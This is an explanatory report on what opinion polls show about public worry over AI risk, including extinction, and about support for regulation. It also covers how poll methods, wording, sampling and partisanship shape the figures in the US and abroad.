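# Public worry about AI risk and support for regulation: what the polls show

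## How polls measure worry about AI

Pollsters regularly ask people, most often in the United States, whether artificial intelligence (AI) worries them, whether it could end humanity, and whether governments should regulate it, slow it down or ban parts of it. As early as 1987, the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what effect AI would have on society, and 20% expected more good than harm, while 39% expected more harm than good. When Monmouth University (2023) asked the same question in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, 9% expected more good and 41% more harm. Polls have multiplied since. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), last updated in January 2024, lists 45 surveys, most of them from 2023.

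Between January and May 2023, four pollsters asked Americans about human extinction from AI, or something close to it, and their figures ranged from 4% to 61%. Public opinion did not change that much in four months. In a 2025 review of the field, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, how they find respondents and when they ask.

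### Who answers

A poll estimates the views of a whole population by questioning a few hundred or a few thousand people. The estimate is easiest to defend when the pollster selects participants at random. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, invites people at randomly drawn home addresses to join a standing group, called a probability panel, which it surveys online. This gives nearly every US adult some chance of selection. Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania and Ipsos (with its KnowledgePanel) also use randomly recruited panels (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, is another probability-based pollster. Monmouth University and Quinnipiac University poll by telephone, mostly using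 randomly generated numbers.

People sign up for an opt-in panel themselves, often after seeing a banner ad or social media post, and earn money or other rewards for completing surveys. YouGov draws its samples from such a panel. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, has run polls through YouGov, so those polls use the same method.

No sample mirrors the population exactly, so pollsters of both kinds weight the answers. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the country and 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts double. Before weighting, YouGov also draws a random target sample from a large Census Bureau survey and picks panel members who match the people in it. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster has measured. People who join online panels may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, schooling and party, and that difference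 could especially skew a poll about AI. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, checked for this in their opt-in sample for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI, but weighting by internet use barely changed the overall results. The check could not include people who never go online.

A poll's margin of error covers only the chance error that comes from interviewing a random sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample at 95% confidence, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 805 respondents and an even split, that is 3.5 percentage points. Monmouth gives 5.7 points for its January 2023 poll of 805 people because it allows for the design of the sample, including uneven weights. The poll is therefore about as precise as a simple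 random sample of 300 people. For an April 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 people, the formula gives 0.7 points. But the formula assumes random selection, and YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel, so the actual error could be larger. If the panel is skewed, interviewing more of its members does not correct that.

A poll on another subject shows how misleading opt-in surveys can be. In December 2023 an opt-in survey by YouGov for *The Economist* found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its own panel the same question the next month, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* attributes the gap to "bogus respondents", who click through surveys with as little effort as possible to collect the reward and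 often claim to be young or Hispanic. In an earlier Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Respondents who agree with everything distort estimates of rare beliefs more than common ones. If they make up 5% of a sample, a belief that 3% of people hold will show up at about 8%, while a belief that 43% hold will show up at about 46%. Most headline figures on AI worry are closer to the second case, so a few extra points would not change their meaning. Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, defended opt-in polls, arguing that they were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election and that the effect of the method varies with the subgroup and the topic. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three screening methods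 on 11,114 opt-in respondents: trap questions, a commercial prescreening system, and matching people to a national voter file. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method did so reliably, and voter-file matching increased the errors because it removed genuine respondents.

### The baseline before ChatGPT

The most detailed early picture of American opinion comes from Zhang and Dafoe (2019), writing for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford. Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that they surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. The survey was online, and the sample was matched down from 2,387 responses.

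Zhang and Dafoe's best-known finding is that 82% of Americans thought AI, robots or both should be carefully managed. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* traces the question to a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, which asked Europeans whether they agreed that these "are technologies that require careful management". In the American sample, 52% totally agreed, 30% tended to agree, 6% disagreed and 12% did not know. In the European Union, 88% agreed. Zhang and Dafoe also randomly assigned respondents to see "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" in the question, and agreement hardly differed between the groups.

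GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports that 91% of 4,000 Americans surveyed in early 2023 agreed that AI requires careful management. Agreement with this statement is a weak measure of worry, because hardly anyone prefers careless management and a person can agree while feeling quite relaxed about the technology. With agreement already at 91%, the figure also has little room to rise if concern grows.

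Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also rated global risks, and AI ranked near the bottom. In GovAI's published tables, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, the same as synthetic biology and lower than any of the other 13 risks. Natural disasters received 69% and cyber attacks 68%. AI scored 2.29 on expected impact, compared with 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction, and only a failure to address climate change scored lower. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human, 12% of respondents expected an extremely bad outcome, a category that explicitly included human extinction. Another 22% expected a bad outcome on balance, and 26% expected a good or extremely good one.

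### Asking about extinction in early 2023

Monmouth interviewed 805 adults by telephone in late January 2023. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults its extinction question on 3 April, and a few days later asked 1,000 adult citizens a longer set of questions. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults on 14 April through Prolific, an opt-in platform. Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults online in May for the poll behind Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). Ipsos reported a "credibility interval" of 2 points, a term pollsters generally use instead of "margin of error" when they have not drawn the sample at random.

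| Poll | Question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | How worried that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | Very or somewhat worried | 55% |
| YouGov, 3 April | How concerned that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | How likely AI is to end humanity, with no date | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
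| Elsey and Moss, April | How likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next 10 or 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 9% (10 years), 22% (50 years) |
| Rethink Priorities, same survey | Which listed cause is "most likely to cause human extinction" | AI | 4% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | Agree or disagree that AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future" | Agree | 61% |

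Only Monmouth University had an earlier figure for comparison, having asked the same question in spring 2015, when 44% were worried. The 11-point rise to 55% is larger than chance would explain, since the margin of error on the difference is under 8 points even with a generous allowance for the design of both samples. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. Over the same years, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed (42%, then 41%), so the increase was in worry about extinction and not about AI as a whole. The level of worry is harder to interpret than the rise, because respondents who worry that AI "could eventually pose a threat" may not expect it to kill anyone.

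The 61% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is the highest figure, and the question made it the easiest to reach. (The wording in the table is from Ipsos's own summary of the result.) Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, particularly when they have no opinion or find the question confusing. Pew gave this tendency, called acquiescence, as one reason it would never have used the agree/disagree form for the Holocaust question. The Ipsos statement is also worded as if AI certainly has uncontrollable effects and only their severity is in doubt. AI Impacts lists a bolder statement from 2017, when Morning Consult asked 2,200 people whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 50% agreed. Six years later, Rethink Priorities made people choose among causes of extinction, and 4% picked AI. The samples differ, but worry about extinction was rising over that period, so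 a change in opinion cannot explain the drop.

A weakness of YouGov's first poll was that it asked about extinction only after asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a six-month pause in AI development, a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media, YouGov dropped the intelligence question from the second poll and moved the pause question after the extinction items. It also listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible, as 10% did. Again, 46% were concerned, so question order explains little of this result. YouGov has since turned the extinction question into a series.

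A more serious objection is that "how concerned are you" is ambiguous. Elsey and Moss point out that respondents may take it to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the thought makes them. Almost everyone would regard human extinction as very bad, so someone who puts the chance near zero can still answer "very concerned", and the pollster can't tell which meaning they had in mind.

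The second YouGov poll partly answers the objection, because it asked about likelihood separately and 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. But respondents seem to use "somewhat likely" loosely too. In the same poll, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years from any cause. Respondents also ranked the nine possible causes differently by concern and by likelihood, with AI fifth for concern and seventh for likelihood.

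Elsey and Moss asked the likelihood question about specific periods, and the figures fell to 9% for the next 10 years and 22% for the next 50. The most common answer was "not at all likely". Part of the fall may come from their answer scale, which included "only slightly likely" below the cut-off. Some people who chose that answer might have told YouGov "somewhat likely". A scale can also raise the figure. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,001 voters how concerned they were about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race, and offered the answers extremely, very, somewhat and not at all concerned. Three of those four answers express concern, and 76% chose one of them.

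Numerical estimates of AI risk can vary widely between polls. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First gave people six options for the risk of extinction from AI in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In a Rethink Priorities survey that June, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 15%. The gap is so large that neither number can be a firm belief that most people already held before the survey.

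Rankings measure how AI compares with other risks in people's minds. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick one risk from a list, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% chose pandemics and 4% chose AI, which came last. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to cause extinction, but nuclear war even more likely, isn't counted in AI's share. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that AI could be many people's second choice, which the question wouldn't show. The 4% therefore shows how few people put AI first, but it is a poor estimate of how many take the risk seriously.

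None of these items measures how much AI is on people's minds. When Elsey and Moss asked about this directly, 72% said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Dreksler and colleagues distinguish between what people think, feel, and do about AI, and note that the great majority of survey questions measure only what people think.

Polls also differ on which age groups worry most, and the sampling method may be part of the reason. In Monmouth's telephone poll, worry about extinction rose with age, from 46% of adults under 35 to 61% of those aged 55 and over, and its 2015 poll showed a similar tendency. In YouGov's second poll, which used an opt-in sample, concern fell with age, from 60% of adults under 30 to 30% of those 65 and older. Elsey and Moss, who also used an opt-in sample, found that younger people were more likely to call extinction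 likely. Bogus respondents who pose as young adults and say yes to everything would produce such a pattern, and 25% of YouGov's sample said they were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. But such respondents should also have inflated young adults' concern about nuclear weapons and world war, and YouGov found no age gap for either. Monmouth's age groups were also small. The overall figures on extinction from opt-in polls are more trustworthy than their breakdowns by age.

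## How worried Americans are, and where AI ranks among their concerns

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked members of its probability panel whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Because the question is the same each time, comparing the answers shows whether Americans have become more worried about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the results of all six surveys.

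| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase, 14 points, came between December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the following summer. That rise is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error on the difference between two polls is √(m₁² + m₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are the margins of each poll. Even if both polls had a margin of 5 points, almost three times what Pew gives for 2026, the margin on the difference would be 7.1 points.

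The rise from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 is also within the margin of error. Pew gives a margin of 1.8 points for the 3,488 people it surveyed in 2026. For the 5,023 people in the 2025 survey, the formula for a simple random sample gives 1.4 points, though the true margin is probably a little higher. The margin for the change between the two surveys is therefore at least 2.3 points. On this measure, overall concern jumped once and then stayed level for three years.

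In its first survey, in 2021, Pew began the question by explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew changed the wording before its December 2022 survey, when the share who were more concerned than excited was only one percentage point higher, so the change doesn't explain the later jump.

### Young adults and the 2026 downturn

Concern about AI has risen among young adults and fallen among people aged 50 to 64, while the overall share has stayed level. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in 2021, 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. They were the least worried age group in 2021 but no longer are. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

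Age groups have wider margins of error than the full sample. If only 350 people under 30 had answered each time, the margin on the difference between two surveys would be about 7.4 points. The 13-point rise since 2023 is well above that, but the 8-point rise since 2025 is only slightly larger. Bogus respondents are unlikely to explain either rise, because Pew's panel is not opt-in.

Bentley University and Gallup found the same change among young adults when they asked a different question, whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who said it does more harm was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share of this age group who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026.

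Among all adults, however, the Bentley-Gallup series differs considerably from Pew's. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses' use of AI also rose for two years, to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. A headline could therefore correctly report either a sharp rise in negative views since 2025 or almost no change since 2023.

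Pew may have found no such dip because it asks a different question. Bentley and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm or good, and 52% of respondents in 2026 said it does equal amounts of both. Pew asks how people feel about AI spreading further into daily life. Someone can think AI has done no great harm so far and still be uneasy about having more of it.

Jobs are a large part of the worry. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Fewer people fear for their own work. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

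Other pollsters ask whether AI's effects will be good or bad. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked Pew's panel about the next 20 years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* covers the next decade, and YouGov (2026) gave no time frame. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI would do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives.

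| 2026 poll | AI's effect on | Negative, or more harm | Positive, or more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Society | 40% | 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The United States | 42% | 17% |
| YouGov | Society | 46% | 31% |
| Gallup | Harm and good in general | 39% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Day-to-day life | 53% | 34% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, by 15 to 30 points. Roser, who compared five surveys for Our World in Data, also found more negative than positive answers in each. The negative share depends heavily on the other answers available. Quinnipiac's question had only two sides, and 53% chose the negative one. Bentley and Gallup also offered a middle answer, which more than half of the sample chose, while 39% chose the negative one.

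### Worry about extinction since 2023

In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024, then rose again. It was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in November 2023, when YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, reported a YouGov figure of 36% for late 2024. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. In the survey that ended on 2 April 2026, 45% were concerned, including 18% who were very concerned and 27% who were somewhat concerned.

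The 10-point fall to 36% was probably real. The first survey was very large, so most of the uncertainty comes from the late 2024 survey of 1,110 people, which had a margin of error of about 4 points. The rise from 37% to 45% is also larger than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 5.5 points if the March 2025 survey was as precise as YouGov's others that year. By spring 2026, after three years of rapid progress in AI, worry about extinction was about as common as in the first survey.

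Another YouGov result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact level of concern. In early 2026, 41% of respondents told YouGov they were concerned about the possibility that any technology would end the human race. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should worry about technology in general as about AI. Yet the broader question drew no more concern than the one about AI, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Many respondents seem to react to the word in the question without considering what it covers.

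Quinnipiac got a much higher figure in September 2026, when 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% of them very concerned. Part of the gap with YouGov comes from people who have no opinion. In YouGov's April survey, 18% chose "not sure", while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among YouGov respondents who gave an opinion, 55% were concerned.

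The wording probably explains much of the remaining difference, because Quinnipiac asked only about a potential threat. Quinnipiac also asked five months later, after what it described as recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Monmouth is a closer comparison because it also asked about a possible threat, and it found 55% worried in January 2023. The wording isn't identical, but Quinnipiac's figure is 18 points higher, which suggests that more people now accept that AI could be dangerous on that scale.

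Quinnipiac's question about extinction could cover people using AI to cause it as well as AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Some Americans also worry about how people might treat AI. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023. Moral concern for AI systems grew between the two years, and so did opposition to building sentient ones. By 2023, one in five adults believed some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI.

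YouGov found much less sympathy for AI in April 2026. Only 7% said that some AI systems were already conscious, and 14% said that conscious systems should have legal rights or protections, while 55% said they should not and 30% were unsure. The two surveys asked their questions differently, so the lower figures don't show that concern has collapsed. AIMS asks people how far they agree with statements about sentient AI, which can inflate agreement because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. YouGov asked a yes-or-no question with "not sure" as an option. When so many people are undecided, the question format can change the result a lot.

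### Experts and the public

AI experts in the United States are far more optimistic about AI than the general public. Pew Research Center surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024 and published the results in 2025. It found the 1,013 experts among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned. The survey also found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

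Experts' lower level of worry does not show that the public would worry less if it knew more. Many experts have also built careers on AI and stand to gain from its success. Pew's results describe only the experts who responded, because no complete list of AI experts exists from which to draw a random sample. In the late 2024 YouGov survey, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely than respondents overall to be concerned about extinction (49% versus 36%), though self-described knowledge is not expertise.

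### From Republican to Democratic worry

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the gap has closed. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats, counting independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The figure for Democrats was 31% in 2021.

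In 2026 Democrats became more worried than Republicans on several measures. In YouGov's April survey, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

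Liberals and conservatives have also diverged in how much they worry about AI causing human extinction, because liberals have become more worried and conservatives have not. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious possible explanation. It best fits the answers about government, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Views of AI companies moved in the same directions. The two parties were nearly equal in 2024, but by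 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies.

Partisanship has probably widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but it did not cause the worry. Democratic concern about AI in daily life had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, Republicans' trust in business use of AI fell from 41% to 35% in the past year, although they remain the most trusting group.

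### How much the issue matters to voters

None of these questions measures salience, meaning how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. For decades, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. The category closest to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is "Advancement of computers/technology", which drew 1% or less every month from March to September 2026. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration.

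This question undercounts AI somewhat. A person who fears losing a job to AI might answer "jobs", and Gallup would count that under unemployment. But unemployment also drew only 1% in September, so moving all those answers to AI would hardly change its rank.

A poll of 3,008 registered voters for *The Argument*, an online magazine, measured both whether they expected AI to cause human extinction and whether they considered AI a top issue. It ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction,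 which is barely higher than the share among all voters.

Voters who didn't choose AI may still care about it, since they could pick only two issues. But anyone who firmly expected AI to wipe out humanity would have good reason to rank it above the price of groceries. Most of these voters either don't hold the belief very firmly or don't connect it with anything a politician could do. Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, argues that the danger stays theoretical as long as people don't see AI's effects in their own lives. YouGov's April survey supports this, since 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own life a lot, and 74% knew nobody who had lost work or pay because of it.

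Jain also argues that opinion could move quickly once the danger feels real, and compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally, would be unpopular, but in Jain's account they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court had done it. Gallup recorded a larger shift with the financial crisis, as the share of Americans naming an economic problem as the country's most important rose from 17% in January 2007 to 86% in February 2009.

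Both comparisons show that an issue can quickly become a leading public concern, but they don't show that AI will. Many people lost jobs, homes and savings in the financial crisis, and abortion had been the subject of decades of organised campaigning on both sides. Concern can also fade. In September 2026, 1% of respondents named abortion in answer to Gallup's question, the same share as named computers and technology. Job losses seem the most likely way for AI to become a leading issue, because most Americans already expect them and would notice them in their own communities. Worry about extinction may take longer to make AI a leading issue, unless an incident short of catastrophe makes the danger seem concrete.

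*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities for the November 2026 midterm elections. Earlier in October, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years.

AI was an issue in the 2026 midterm campaign. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), describes candidates of both parties running on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These issues are closer to voters' daily lives than extinction is. The AI policy publication Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not appear to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that campaign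 groups favouring AI safety did well and industry-backed groups did poorly. The groups' results are weak evidence about voters' priorities, because a group can back winning candidates whom people chose for other reasons.

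## How worry differs between countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In the first half of 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries a question from its American surveys, about whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited, the same share as in Italy and more than in any other country surveyed. The median across the 25 countries was 34%. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in 10, and through a probability panel in Australia.

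| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Mexico | 35% | 47% | 13% | 5% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
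| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Pew's figures only partly support the common description of a worried West and a relaxed Asia and Latin America. The four English-speaking countries in the table are all above the median, and the four Asian countries in the survey are all below it. But Brazil is almost level with the United States, and Argentina (39%) and Mexico are also above the median, while Germany and Sweden (31%) are below it.

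The low figures for India and South Korea have different causes. A quarter of Indians gave no answer, and among those who answered, 26% were more concerned than excited. Nearly all South Koreans answered, but most chose "equally both". Including people who gave that answer, 77% of South Koreans and 83% of Japanese were at least as concerned as excited, compared with 88% of Americans. Many people in East Asia seem to worry about AI, but fewer feel that the worries outweigh the attractions.

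### Nervousness and excitement in the Ipsos surveys

The polling firm Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022. It asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people nervous and whether they make people excited, so the same person can say yes to both. In 2025, an average of 53% across 30 countries were nervous and 52% excited, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. In the 2026 edition, which covered 32 countries, 50% were nervous and about as many were excited.

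The average has hardly moved since 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the share of people who are nervous at 52% in 2025, up two points from the year before and one point below Ipsos' own figure. It also notes that the set of countries has changed over time, which can move the average even if nobody changes their mind. For example, adding two countries where 30% are nervous to 30 countries that average 53% would lower the average to 51.6%, a drop about half as large as the one Ipsos recorded between 2025 and 2026.

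In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that people in the English-speaking countries (the US, Canada, Australia and Britain) were all more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere. Latin American excitement is consistent with Pew's high figure for Brazil because people can be both hopeful and worried, as another international survey found in Brazil.

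### Rising worry in 17 countries

That survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which helped fund it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,001 in each country. Brazilians were among the most optimistic about AI, yet 75% of them were worried.

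An earlier study in the same programme, published in 2023, included some of the same questions. It surveyed people in 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The two surveys had different respondents, but the changes between them are large.

| Average across 17 countries | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
| Consider AI systems trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
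| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 50% | 41% |
| Think regulation is needed | 71% | 71% |

Worry rose in 15 of the 17 countries, and in Brazil it went from 49% to 75%. It also jumped in Pew's American surveys during the same period, so the rise in the United States was probably part of a wider one. Two surveys taken two years apart can't show whether the other countries also changed mostly in the first few months after ChatGPT appeared.

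The change in worry over time is more informative than its level, which depends on how a survey measures it. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. They counted people as worried if they chose "moderately", "very" or "extremely" on a five-point scale. By this measure, 70% of Japanese were worried, but only 28% told Pew that they were more concerned than excited. Someone who is moderately worried and equally excited would count as worried in Gillespie's survey but not as more concerned than excited in Pew's.

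Translation adds more uncertainty. Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the questions and others translate them back into English, which catches wrong meanings but is less good at catching differences in strength. A correct translation of "worried" or "nervous" can still sound milder or more serious than the English word, and then people with the same feelings will give different answers.

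Demand for regulation did not grow along with worry, perhaps because demand was already high. Across all 47 countries, 70% of people thought regulation was needed, ranging from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. People also agreed with almost every kind of regulation they were asked about: 76% favored international law, 69% regulation by national government or existing regulators, and 65% regulation by the industry that uses or develops AI. Respondents rated each option separately on an agree/disagree scale, so people's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised all of these figures. The results are good evidence that people want some kind of oversight, but weaker evidence about who should provide it.

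Only 43% thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate. However, 83% did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country, so many were probably expressing general confidence rather than judging particular laws. Residents of countries under the EU's AI Act were no more satisfied with the rules, or aware of them, than people in other advanced economies. The survey ended just before the Act's first obligations took effect.

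### Britain

Britons are clearly more worried about AI than average in Ipsos' survey, but only slightly more in Pew's. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in 2026, 62% of Britons said products and services using AI made them nervous, 12 points above the international average, and only 29% said they were excited. Pew found that 39% of Britons were more concerned than excited about AI, five points above its international median and 11 points below the American figure.

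In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Women were also more worried than men in some of the other countries Pew surveyed.

Gillespie and colleagues name the UK, with Australia, Canada and the United States, among the countries where the use of AI at work grew most between 2022 and 2024, but wider use has not reassured the British. In the UK, 37% of people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 42% across all 47 countries. Half disagreed that existing laws and safeguards were adequate, and 33% agreed. The UK was also among the countries with the fastest growth in the share of people who would trust AI more if organisations used safeguards such as human oversight or independent checks. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2025 British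 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as further evidence that people want regulation.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry in Britain was rising by September 2026. YouGov published it during a week of public warnings about AI, so part of the rise may be a temporary reaction to the news. The same month, YouGov asked Britons whether AI "ending all human life" was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Its American series asks about concern instead, so comparing the answers does not show which country is more afraid of extinction.

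### Why some countries worry more

National income explains less of the difference between countries than is usually suggested. Using the International Monetary Fund's classification, Gillespie and colleagues found that 64% of people in advanced economies were worried, compared with 56% in emerging ones. Among Pew's 25 countries, classified the same way, the median share of people more concerned than excited is 37% in the 14 advanced economies and 32% in the 11 emerging ones. Leaving out people who gave no answer narrows that gap to about four points. South Korea, Israel, Japan and Germany are all rich but fall below Pew's overall median.

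When Gillespie and colleagues asked about specific risks, such as hacking, misinformation and job loss, the gap almost disappeared. On average, 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were concerned. The two groups differed much more in how positively they felt about AI. In emerging economies, 74% of people were excited about it and 82% were optimistic, compared with 51% and 61% in advanced ones.

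People in emerging economies remained more positive about AI after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education. Age could otherwise have explained part of the difference, because poorer countries tend to have younger populations and older adults were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of Pew's 25 countries. In Greece, the gap was 59% to 18%.

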